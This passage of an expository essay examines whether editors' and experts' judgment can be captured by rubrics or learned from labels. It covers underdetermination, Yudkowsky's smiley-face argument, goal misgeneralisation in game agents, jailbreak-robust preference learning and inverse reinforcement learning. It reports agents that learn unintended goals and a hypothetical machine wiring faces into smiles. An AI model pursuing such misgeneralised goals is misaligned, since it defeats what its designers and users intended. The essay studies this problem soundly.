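Spangher and colleagues expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but criteria captured about 85 per cent of the predictable preference in votes on jokes. The two strongest criteria were misdirection followed by a reveal, and how likely people were to share the joke. The second comes close to asking the judge model whether people will like the joke, so it has the same weakness as the surgeons' instruction to determine how hard they could push. Spangher and colleagues accept that what counts as articulable depends on the judge. A criterion may be enough for a language model that has read millions of jokes but useless to the editor's new assistant.

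People also interpret written criteria differently. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, while extra rules did not.

In general, expert selections were the easiest to capture in criteria and crowd votes were the hardest. For academic papers, the articulated share was 64 per cent for prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. For "best of" lists in fiction, there was no gap. These results are only limited evidence that an editor's taste can be written into a rubric, because the full model often predicted expert selections poorly. A model that has learned little of the editors' taste can't be used to measure how much of it the criteria leave out.

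The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues see this as support for Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. They found the pattern within each type of choice, so the difference between crowds and experts doesn't fully explain it. It could still have another cause, because large numbers of votes or citations depend partly on what people happen to see. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that citation counts measure attention.

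Two people also read texts that the full model rated highly and the criteria model rated poorly. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea in these texts. They could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further. Texts without this pattern of ratings tended to overuse idioms.

### Choosing by rubric

A gap in AUC matters in practice if it changes which text gets chosen. Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts, such as the answers to one question, from which people had picked some and passed over others, and checked whether each model's top choice was among those picked. When the models disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria model. The ratio was 2.1 for conference acceptances and 1.5 for story upvotes. The full model was right more often in 13 of the 16 tasks they tested this way.

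Spangher and colleagues then compared the two models' rankings of machine-written text. For each prompt, three language models wrote 18 stories or answers under instructions ranging from casual to literary, and the researchers added some human-written ones. The full model's top-ranked text was at about the 70th percentile in the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked text was at about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. So selecting by the full model kept more of what the criteria rewarded than the reverse.

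For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue, which had full marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff. Each model ranked the other's top choice about tenth out of 22.

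Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by stated criteria loses preferences that the criteria leave out. If so, training on rubric rewards could gradually remove qualities that readers like but the rubric omits. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because the researchers did not ask readers which machine-written stories they preferred or train a model on either set of scores. Some of the difference between the full model and the criteria model also results from their design. The full model can use the criteria scores as well as the text, whereas the criteria model cannot use anything else the full model has learned.

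Spangher and colleagues argue only that several other explanations fail to account for the gaps, and do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They also point out that no expert wrote a rubric for the study. A rubric by the editor might do better than the criteria they collected, but they estimate that it would have to contain something their searches were unlikely to find.

### Journal tiers

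Gong, Li and Zhou gave language models instructions based on experts' criteria in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026). They turned published articles into short research pitches that gave the question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The models had to identify which of four journal tiers had published each article. Their most detailed test used 120 management pitches, and they trained models on 4,479 others labelled with the correct tier.

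| Who or what judged the pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model, a small one called Qwen3-4B | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of 48 journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of 174 junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Eleven frontier models with written criteria, on average | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Frontier models here are the most capable general models available in March 2026. The experts' majority vote is somewhat unreliable, because each pitch had only about three expert ratings and Gong and colleagues left out the 31 pitches on which the experts tied. The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of labels that wrote out its reasoning before answering. It scored 40.3 per cent, well below the models that learned to give the tier directly.

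The winning model may not have learned to judge ideas. Gong and colleagues sorted 19 management journals into tiers themselves and gave every article its journal's tier. An expert who recognises a weak idea from a famous journal is therefore marked wrong. An article's tier also depends on where its authors chose to submit it and on what editors thought of its methods and results, which the pitches leave out. Prestigious journals may also favour certain subjects and ways of writing, which a model could learn to recognise.

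Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a proxy for a field's evaluation, not as a measure of merit. They argue that surface cues can't explain the result, because the same models scored close to chance before fine-tuning, even though their pretraining data probably covered journal rankings. But this doesn't rule out surface cues. Before fine-tuning, a model might be able to identify a pitch's topic, such as the personalities of company founders, and learn only from the labels which tier publishes such work.

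They also tested the models on pitches cut to a short statement of the idea, which still revealed the subject. The score of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55 to 49.2 per cent, so it wasn't relying mainly on the details they had removed. A smaller fine-tuned model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent. The two had done about equally well on the full pitches, so no one could have told from those scores that the smaller model depended so heavily on how the pitches were written.

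Much of the fine-tuned models' advantage may come from having learned the field's boundaries between tiers. Six of the eleven frontier models never used the lowest tier, and one put 87 per cent of the pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues asked instead which of two pitches had appeared in the better journal, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the same model without fine-tuning and 78.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 High. The human experts similarly agreed moderately about which pitches were better but hardly at all about which tier each belonged in.

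A test using submissions to a single journal would separate judgement from prestige more clearly, because a model couldn't succeed by recognising the kind of work that famous journals publish. The model would still have to account for the editors' preferences for certain subjects, but those are part of their judgement.

### What investors want to read

Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes how Bridgewater, an investment firm, tried both approaches on documents that its investors sort through every day. Three of the six tasks involved judging relevance, such as whether a news article would interest an investment professional. The other three mostly involved finding where the useful part of a document or email ended and the boilerplate began.

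Frontier models got about 50 per cent right when the prompt only stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and changed some of the questions. For example, news of a small company's stock market launch is relevant to finance but of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies. The experts therefore replaced the choice between relevant and irrelevant with three labels, one of which was "relevant but uninteresting". The best prompted model reached 78.2 per cent, and software that searched for better prompts did not improve on this.

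A model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 84.7 per cent, making about 30 per cent fewer mistakes than the best prompted model. Thinking Machines presents this as evidence that prompts convey only what experts can put into words, although written prompts had already raised the score by about 28 points and labels added another 6.5. With a standard training method, the same model reached only 73.5 per cent, below the best prompted model, and it moved ahead only after the team had tried several ways of improving the training.

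Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, and many of the labels were wrong. To correct them, the team trained a model on the labels, then sent experts the examples where the model disagreed with them. This saved the experts a lot of time, but it would miss any mistake the labellers made so consistently that the model learned it.

The two companies ran this test themselves, and both had an interest in the result. Thinking Machines sells the training service that Bridgewater used, and Bridgewater's investors decided which answers were right. Letting the investors decide is fine if the aim is to match their judgement, but nobody outside the two companies has checked how well the model matches it.

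### Guidance the experts hadn't given

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) revisited Michalski and Chilausky's comparison, with tutors instead of plant pathologists. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert mathematics tutors about how they respond to a child's mistake and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to write down how the experts think, based on 320 tutoring conversations that each included a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake.

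They then gave the guides to people who had never tutored mathematics. Each person wrote replies to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Without any guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the interview guide they scored 0.43 below, and with the guide drawn from the conversations they scored 0.09 above. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the interview guide, so the advantage of the conversation guide seems to come from the experts' replies.

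The difference in caring accounted for about four fifths of the advantage over the interview guide, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The guide drawn from the conversations tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60 per cent of its readers' replies opened with something like "Good try". The interview guide lists encouragement as only one of ten possible strategies. Any of the four tutors could surely have said "start by praising the effort" if someone had asked what to put first.

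The result shows that the experts' own account left out something useful. Cho and colleagues see this as confirming Polanyi's view that we know more than we can tell, but the missing advice fits on one line, so it could be put into words and may not have been tacit judgement. They also tested general teaching tips from two university websites, this time with GPT-4o writing the replies. Overall, these tips did not do significantly worse than the guide drawn from the conversations. They did as well or better on caring, but clearly worse on usefulness. So the conversations contained something specific to teaching mathematics, though there was little evidence of it in the novices' replies.

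GPT-4o gave the replies it wrote using the guide higher marks than the experts' own replies, so the guide may describe what GPT-4o rates highly at least as well as what the tutors value. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of the replies, and their ratings agreed with GPT-4o's fairly well on caring (a rank correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Other recent models gave similar results. An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, did better with the interview guide than with a guide it had drawn from the conversations itself.

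Cho and colleagues compared written guides only with each other, so they couldn't tell how much of the tutors' skill was missing from every guide. To measure that, they would need to train a model directly on the expert tutors' replies. If experienced tutors preferred this model's replies to those written with the best guide, that would show that the expert tutors' replies contain something not written in the guide.

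## Many different rules fit the same labels

Two of Gong and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned from the same labels and scored almost alike on full research pitches, but one did far worse than the other on shortened ones. The labels had suited both ways of judging equally well. Underdetermination, the fact that a finite set of labels is consistent with many different rules, makes such results possible. The argument from it runs as follows:

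1. A judge can label only finitely many cases, and the learner will meet others.
2. Many different rules give her verdict on every case she has labelled.
3. Some of these rules give opposite verdicts on cases she hasn't labelled.
4. So the labels alone can't determine which rule the learner adopts. Something else has to, such as the learner's design, the order of its examples or what it learned earlier.

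### Sixty-four rules left over

Suppose the screening program has only four facts about each story: whether the ending follows from what the characters do, whether the story runs over 4,000 words, whether it is in the first person, and whether it contains dialogue. Four yes-or-no answers allow 2⁴ = 16 kinds of story. A rule accepts or rejects each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. The editor labels ten stories, all of different kinds. A rule that agrees with all ten labels can accept or reject each of the remaining six kinds, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit.

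For each of the six unlabelled kinds of story, 32 of these rules accept it and 32 reject it, so a learner with no preference among the rules could do no better than chance. An eleventh label would cut the list to 32 rules, but those would still split evenly on each of the other five kinds, so this learner needs a label for every kind of story.

The learner would do much better if it considered fewer rules. Suppose it considers only rules that depend on one feature, such as "accept if there is dialogue" or "accept if there is no dialogue". There are eight of these, and any two disagree about at least eight kinds of story. Only six kinds are unlabelled, so any two rules disagree about some labelled kind, and at most one rule can fit all ten labels. If one does, the learner can use it to judge every kind of story. This works only because the designer ruled out the other 65,528 rules beforehand,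 and the learner will never find the editor's rule if that rule combines two features.

More labels don't help if they all cover the same few kinds of story. If every long story in the editor's files has a good ending and every short one has a bad ending, ten thousand labels cover at most eight of the 16 kinds, and the rule about length and the rule about endings both fit every label.

### Plus and quus

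Wittgenstein's pupil, who wrote 1,004 after 1,000, had also seen only a finite stretch of the series. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke turns the difficulty on the person who supplies the examples. Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus":

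x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as plus, so the sceptic says she should have answered 5 to be consistent with her past use. She might reply that adding means counting two heaps together, but he can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. She also can't refute him by saying that she is disposed to answer 125, because she is also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and those mistakes aren't part of what she means by "plus".

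An engineer assumes that the editor has a standard and wonders whether her labels reveal it. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that she has one standard rather than another, and he thinks that even a complete record of her thoughts wouldn't show this. Hardly anyone believes that people might mean quus, but an editor's taste is less settled than addition. Her past may not determine how her feeling for endings applies to a story written as a set of recipes, in which case no method of learning could extract the answer from her files.

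### Smiles and happiness

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky makes this argument against Bill Hibbard's proposal to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people can, and would certainly not be fooled by a tiny picture.

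Yudkowsky answers that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. A machine can easily detect that a molecular smiley differs from a human face and still classify the smiley as an example of what it learned to value. Suppose its training data consisted of three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. These labels fit both a concept that includes molecular smileys and one that excludes them. The way the machine generalises determines which concept it acquires, but the right one depends on what Hibbard wants. There are far more alternatives than in the story example. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else.

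He gives the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman on life support. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece might teach a machine to tell the living from the dead, but they couldn't help it decide whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that trouble people about her case had no influence on the labels. The learner in the story example lacked only certain combinations of features it had already met. Here the feature that matters never varied in the training data, like the lava missing from Alice's test maps.

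Yudkowsky adds that Hibbard's machine would be unsafe even if it learned the concept of a smile perfectly, since it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Better generalisation wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the objective. Hibbard later proposed using people's expressions of agreement to help define happiness, and Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

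The wrong concept can fit the labels, but it doesn't follow that a learner would choose it, and a learner that generalised as people do would not.

### What counts as the same type

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus note that everyone who builds neural networks wants them to treat new inputs the same way as old ones "of the same type". But the designer has a particular definition of "type" in mind. When a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer may conclude that it has failed to generalise, but one could equally well conclude that it has been using a different definition all along.

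A designer can avoid surprises by limiting the network to an approved family of rules, as with the learner that considered one feature at a time. The brothers accept that this works for toy problems, but in everyday life people generalise in whatever way suits the context. A tired walker groups a tree stump with an armchair, while someone collecting firewood groups it with a broken branch. A network limited to rules that suit the walker has the common sense its designer built in for that context, but none for collecting firewood.

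So the brothers suggest that a network may need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to share our sense of what is similar. They think a network must also share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that can be injured, if it is to learn from its own experience without a trainer specifying the answers. People also pick up goals from the culture they grow up in.

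Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) note in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* that two networks can agree on tens of thousands of training cases and differ completely on new ones, because of details such as their initial connections. They ask why human experts, who learn from different cases in different orders, still tend to agree about a new case. They suggest that students of a skill begin with similar rules and concepts, which leave similar traces in their brains even after the students stop using them. Later experience then changes each brain differently, but seldom enough to produce totally different responses.

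Beginners' rules therefore have a more lasting effect than the brothers' five stages might suggest, because they limit what a learner later makes of examples. An assistant who opens the files after the editor has told him to look at endings may never think of the rule about length. The publisher could test this by giving one assistant the advice before the files and another only the files, then comparing their verdicts on short stories with good endings.

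The conclusion about bodies is less secure. The argument shows that a learner needs some source of human-like preferences among rules. Growing up with a human body is one source, but the argument doesn't rule out others, and the text people have written may be one.

 

The brothers accepted that networks might succeed at chess, where human needs play little part. Networks have since become far better than people at the game. But a chess program can learn from who wins, so its success doesn't show that it groups positions the way people do.

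### The tank story

The brothers illustrate their point with what they call a legend, in which the army trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on photographs held back from training but failed on a new set. Someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Yudkowsky tells the same story with the weather reversed, and says it might or might not be true.

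The story of the neural network that was trained to detect tanks is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compares dozens of versions, which disagree about the decade, the number of photographs, whose tanks they showed and whether the clue was clouds, the time of day or the way the film was developed. None can be traced to a report of the experiment. The story most likely began with a question at a conference in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that he had heard a talk about detecting tanks and had suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this. One army project of the period did look for tanks in aerial photographs, but its researchers had studied ways to remove overall brightness from the images. The army then classified the final reports, so the rumour may have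 gone uncorrected.

The essay also quotes a similar story with a better source. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that a friend had trained an early network to tell Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and found that one set had a single whole note in a bottom corner of each page, where the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked and agreed that the network was using this difference. Minsky was recalling this decades later, but he says he found the difference himself.

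Such mistakes can be less complete than the one in the legend. In a 2011 experiment that the essay describes, a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs scored 57 per cent there and 36 per cent on another collection. It had relied partly on features of cars and partly on features of the first collection. Researchers now deliberately look for misleading clues like these. Spangher and colleagues, for example, tested whether their criteria reflected facts outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it.

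### The same score, then different behaviour

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues studied this problem by training groups of models that differed only in details such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights or the order of its examples. The models in each group scored almost the same on ordinary held-out data. But image classifiers differed more on altered photographs, and models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

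Because many rules fit the same labels, it is also harder to tell which of two designs is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that two runs of the same medical imaging model can differ significantly because of the random seed, so one design may outperform another by luck. In simulations it calls preliminary, the paper estimates how much more evidence a researcher needs when the comparison accounts for this variation.

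*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that earned a reward if and only if it collected a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully past the obstacles to the end and ignored the coin. The reward specified the intended goal correctly, but the agent had learned to pursue a different one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for.

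*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises two more cases. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Other agents learned to open chests in levels with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, they collected all the keys, though half were useless.

The same behaviour can also fit more than one description of what an agent has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the first agent went to the coin's original location, while *Superintelligent Agents* says it learned to go to the end of the level. Both descriptions fit because the coin had always been at the end. To choose between them, someone would have to build levels where the two places differ.

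*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a very precise test of this kind. The researchers trained models to classify 200,000 different sequences of brackets, using each sequence five times. A model could learn to check whether the brackets nest properly, as in "(())", or only whether there are equally many opening and closing ones. The test sequences, such as "))((", had equal counts but didn't nest, so a model that checked nesting would reject them all and score 100 per cent, while one that only counted would accept them all and score zero. The researchers varied the order of the training sequences, among other things, to find out what influences which rule a model learns.

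A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) states that if an agent's training doesn't distinguish between two goals, the agent may pursue the wrong one in new situations. The lemma shows only that this can happen, not how often it does.

### Asking where the rules differ

If several rules fit the labels, a builder can keep them all and ask the judge about a case on which they disagree. In the example with 64 rules, this saves no labelling, because each answer only halves the list and the judge still has to label all six remaining kinds of story. It saves a lot of labelling when the list is short. If the publisher suspects that the program has learned to judge by either length or endings, he only needs to ask the editor about one short story with a good ending.

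Nobody can list all the rules that a large network might learn, so builders train several networks and look for cases on which they disagree. This works only if the networks have learned different rules. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examined language models that wrote several programs for each of a set of incompletely described tasks. The programs varied more, on average, when the description was incomplete. But on one set of exercises, all ten programs behaved indistinguishably for between 50.3 and 73 per cent of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model. The models often settled on the wrong interpretation, and many of these cases went undetected even with 25 programs instead of five. Agreement among the programs was therefore poor evidence that the description was clear.

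One remedy, proposed in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), is to train several predictors to agree on the labelled cases and disagree as much as possible on a set of unlabelled ones. A few more labels then show which predictor to keep. The unlabelled set has to include cases on which the rules disagree, so this wouldn't help a magazine that never receives short stories with good endings.

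*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a second program, an adversary, to create the missing cases. The adversary keeps changing the training levels to increase the agent's regret, which is the difference between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. An agent that always runs to the end has high regret when the coin is somewhere else, so the adversary produces more such levels and the agent has to learn to go to the coin. Training on high-regret levels reduced goal misgeneralisation. An adversary that selected levels only for low reward might choose ones in which no agent could do well, and the paper shows that agents can then still learn the wrong goal.

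The game could score every new level automatically. With stories, the editor would have to judge each one the adversary invented, and it might invent some she has no settled opinion about.

### Would the simplest rule be right?

People usually prefer the simplest rule that fits, and quus seems absurd partly because of its pointless exception at 57. A learner with the same preference would avoid many strange rules, but which rule is simplest for a program depends on its input. If the input is a grid of pixels, average brightness takes one sum to compute, while detecting a tank takes far more computation. "Over 4,000 words" is likewise much simpler than anything the editor cares about. In the bracket experiment, counting is arguably the simpler rule, because a properly nested sequence must have equal counts and meet a further condition.

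*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small language models trained on mathematical text with equal amounts of correct and incorrect work. When all the errors followed one coherent false rule, models of four sizes gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent of the time, so they showed no preference for correct answers. An earlier draft attributed the shortfall below 50 per cent to the simplicity of the false rules, but the paper withdraws that explanation and draws no conclusion from it.

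When the errors followed many different rules, the correct answer beat any single wrong one much more often, by up to 43 percentage points, but only because the wrong answers divided their probability among themselves. The correct answer's share of the probability didn't rise relative to all the wrong answers combined. These models had contradictory examples, whereas the editor's program has gaps in its examples, so the experiment doesn't test the reply directly. But it suggests that a wrong rule can be as easy to learn as the right one if it is equally coherent.

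### Natural categories

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offers a more ambitious reply, the natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposes that different learners studying the same world will arrive at roughly the same categories. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. Someone across the room from a hot gas, for example, needs to know only its temperature and pressure, not the exact position of each molecule. Any learner with limited memory would do well to keep such summaries and drop the rest. People and machines might then both form a category of trees, even with different bodies, and a few labels would be enough to show which category the judge meant.

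Two studies compared language models trained with different random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far the models' next-word predictions differed during training. The predictions quickly became more alike, then diverged, then slowly grew alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. Predictions also converged less reliably for rare words and for content words, such as nouns, than for common words and function words, such as "of". *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports an "astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of four models, though its researchers examined only one closely.

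Both results mildly support Wentworth's hypothesis, but the models in each study differed only in their seeds, while his hypothesis is about learners as different as people and machines. An older result is evidence against it. The Dreyfus brothers report that a small network Geoffrey Hinton built to learn family relationships sometimes used recognisable features such as generation and nationality, but with some initial connections it learned the same relationships without obviously using those features.

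Even if the hypothesis is true, a system may still learn the wrong rule. "Coin" and "end of the level" are both natural categories, and so are the length of a story and the quality of its ending. A category can also depend on what people use it for. Botanists class tomatoes as fruit and cooks class them as vegetables, both for good reasons. Yudkowsky calls the relevant sense of "smile" an unnatural category because its boundary depends on the speaker's values. The category "belongs in this magazine" seems more like that sense of "smile" than like "tree".

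### Shared practice

On one reading of Wittgenstein, the sceptic who asks about quus is wrong to look inside a single person for what makes 125 the right answer. On this reading, 125 is right because people share a practice of adding, in which they teach one another, check sums and correct mistakes. Fenoglio (2026) applies this to language models in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because following a rule means having a place in a practice where others can challenge what one does and hold one to account.

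This is a plausible account of what makes an answer correct, but the engineer can't use it to predict what a program will do with the next story. Two programs could both be outside the practice, in Fenoglio's sense, even if one agreed with the editor about very short stories and the other rejected them all. No experiment could test his claim, since he says no behavioural evidence can meet his criterion. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the standing it lacks.

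The account does suggest why old labels can become inadequate. Suppose several magazines start publishing stories written as recipes, and editors and readers argue for a few years before agreeing on which are good. A program trained on files from before the argument couldn't have learned the standard, because nobody had one yet. The editor's assistant would learn it by taking part in the argument, while the program would need the editor's new verdicts.

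## Inferring values from human choices

A program that has only learned to predict the editor's verdicts needs new verdicts from her whenever her standard changes. If it had also learned what she was trying to achieve, it could predict some of those new verdicts without her. Value learning is the attempt to have a system infer people's goals from what they do, so that nobody has to write the goals down.

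*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past sales don't show how Danes would respond to a much lower one. Economists therefore used data on how Danes buy and trade cars to estimate what they want from a car, then calculated how Danes would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution. A model that only copied past car buying could not have done this, because there were no purchases to copy under a tax Denmark had never tried. But the economists had to assume how people's choices relate to what they want, and most difficulties in value learning come from that assumption.

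### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry formula, a logistic function, turns the difference between two outputs' scores into the chance that a judge prefers the first. The judge supplies choices, not scores, so builders use the formula in reverse. If A and B have scores a and b, and p is the share of choices that went to A, then

a − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the editor picks story A over story B 73 times in 100. The difference is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.

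| How often A wins | Difference in scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 95% | 3 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The formula's predictions can be wrong. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, each difference is about 1, so A should score about 2 more than C and beat it 88 per cent of the time. But an editor might prefer A to B for its plot, B to C for its prose, and C to A for its ending. Training will still find the scores that come closest, even though no set of scores fits her choices exactly.

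### One hesitant judge or a hundred confident ones

Suppose the editor finds two stories nearly equal and picks A in 73 of 100 readings. Now suppose 100 readers each compare the same stories once, and 73 choose A and 27 choose B, all with certainty. Both datasets have the same counts, so both give an estimated difference in value of about 1. Which story the magazine prints hardly matters in the first case, but in the second, printing A will annoy 27 people who are sure that B is better.

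*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's data, such as who the judge was or what day it was. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the others. This ranking ignores how much each win matters to the people choosing.

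In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off. Suppose 80 users in 100 would each lose one point of value by reading about the Pell Grant, a scheme for low-income students, and the other 20 would each gain ten. Showing the information would produce a net gain of 120 points. But 80 of the 100 choices go against showing it, so it scores about 1.4 lower than omitting it, and the chatbot learns to omit it.

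Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest fitting a range of scores to each answer instead of one number. They tried this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. The method detected the conflict. When they made the model cautious about answers with a wide range of scores, it was much less likely to prefer answers that complied with "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. However, like soft labels, a wide range doesn't show whether one rater was unsure or many raters disagreed.

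### Working backwards from behaviour

People sometimes make a series of connected choices instead of choosing between two things side by side. For example, each turn a driver makes affects which roads she can take next. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, takes behaviour of this kind and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the system looks for behaviour that earns a high total.

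Inferring values from choices is useful when nobody can write the reward down. In chess the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but cleaning a table has no such simple score. The largest practical use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on this estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

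To get from trips to preferences, the method has to assume that drivers mostly choose what suits them. If a driver takes the hill road because she missed her turning, a method that assumes perfect choices will conclude that she likes hills. Most methods therefore assume that people choose well but with some noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual formula:

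P(choice) ∝ e^(β × expected value of the choice)

When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes more likely to take the best option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the comparison formula. But different combinations of β and value can produce the same choices. A driver who takes the hill road 73 per cent of the time may prefer it slightly and choose carefully (a difference in value of 1, with β at 1), or prefer it strongly and choose carelessly (a difference of 10, with β at 0.1).

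Even flawless choices don't determine the reward completely. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour fixes it only up to a term that depends on the situation the person is in. For example, if rewards aren't discounted for delay, adding two points when a driver enters a town and subtracting them when she leaves wouldn't change how she drives. Some researchers handle this by adopting a convention, such as fixing the reward for one action at zero. Others have a less ambitious goal. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which deals with several players who respond to one another, looks only for a reward that would lead to roughly the same responses as the true one.

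Beliefs also make it hard to infer values from choices. A driver who avoids a bridge may dislike bridges or think this one is closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much of an agent's picture of the world can be inferred from its behaviour, and what the agent might do in new conditions given what remains unknown.

### Tired or stricter?

Suppose the publisher checks the times in the editor's files and finds that the editor accepts 4% of stories before noon but only 2% after five o'clock. Stories reach her in random order, so the late ones are no worse on average. Perhaps she wants the same thing all day but misses good stories when she is tired. Or perhaps she thinks a story for this magazine should hold a tired reader's attention, which would make her evening verdicts the better guide. Both explanations fit every verdict she has given, but a screening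 program should apply her morning standard if the first is right and her evening standard if the second is.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her goal, and a "planner", which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all her skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour.

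Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour. This is true because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce the behaviour. So behaviour alone can't rule out any goal. If an agent is known to be perfectly rational, watching it in enough different environments would settle most of the ambiguity about its reward. Watching more environments doesn't help when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

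Here are five of the ways to explain the editor's files:

| Her goal | How she pursues it | What a helpful program should do |
|---|---|---|
| Print the best stories | Well when fresh, badly when tired | Apply her morning standard |
| Print stories that hold a tired reader | Well in the evening, too leniently in the morning | Apply her evening standard |
| Give exactly the verdicts she gives | Perfectly | Copy her |
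| Avoid exactly the verdicts she gives | Perversely, choosing the worst option every time | Do the opposite |
| None | By fixed habit | Anything |

To get more evidence, the publisher could let her sleep and then show her one of the rejected stories again. If she accepts it, the nap may have restored her judgement, or it may have made her easier to please. He could also ask her why she rejected it, and she might say she was tired. He will believe her if he assumes she is honest and knows her reasons, but her files don't establish either. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They think people can read one another's goals only because they already share many of these assumptions.

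### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

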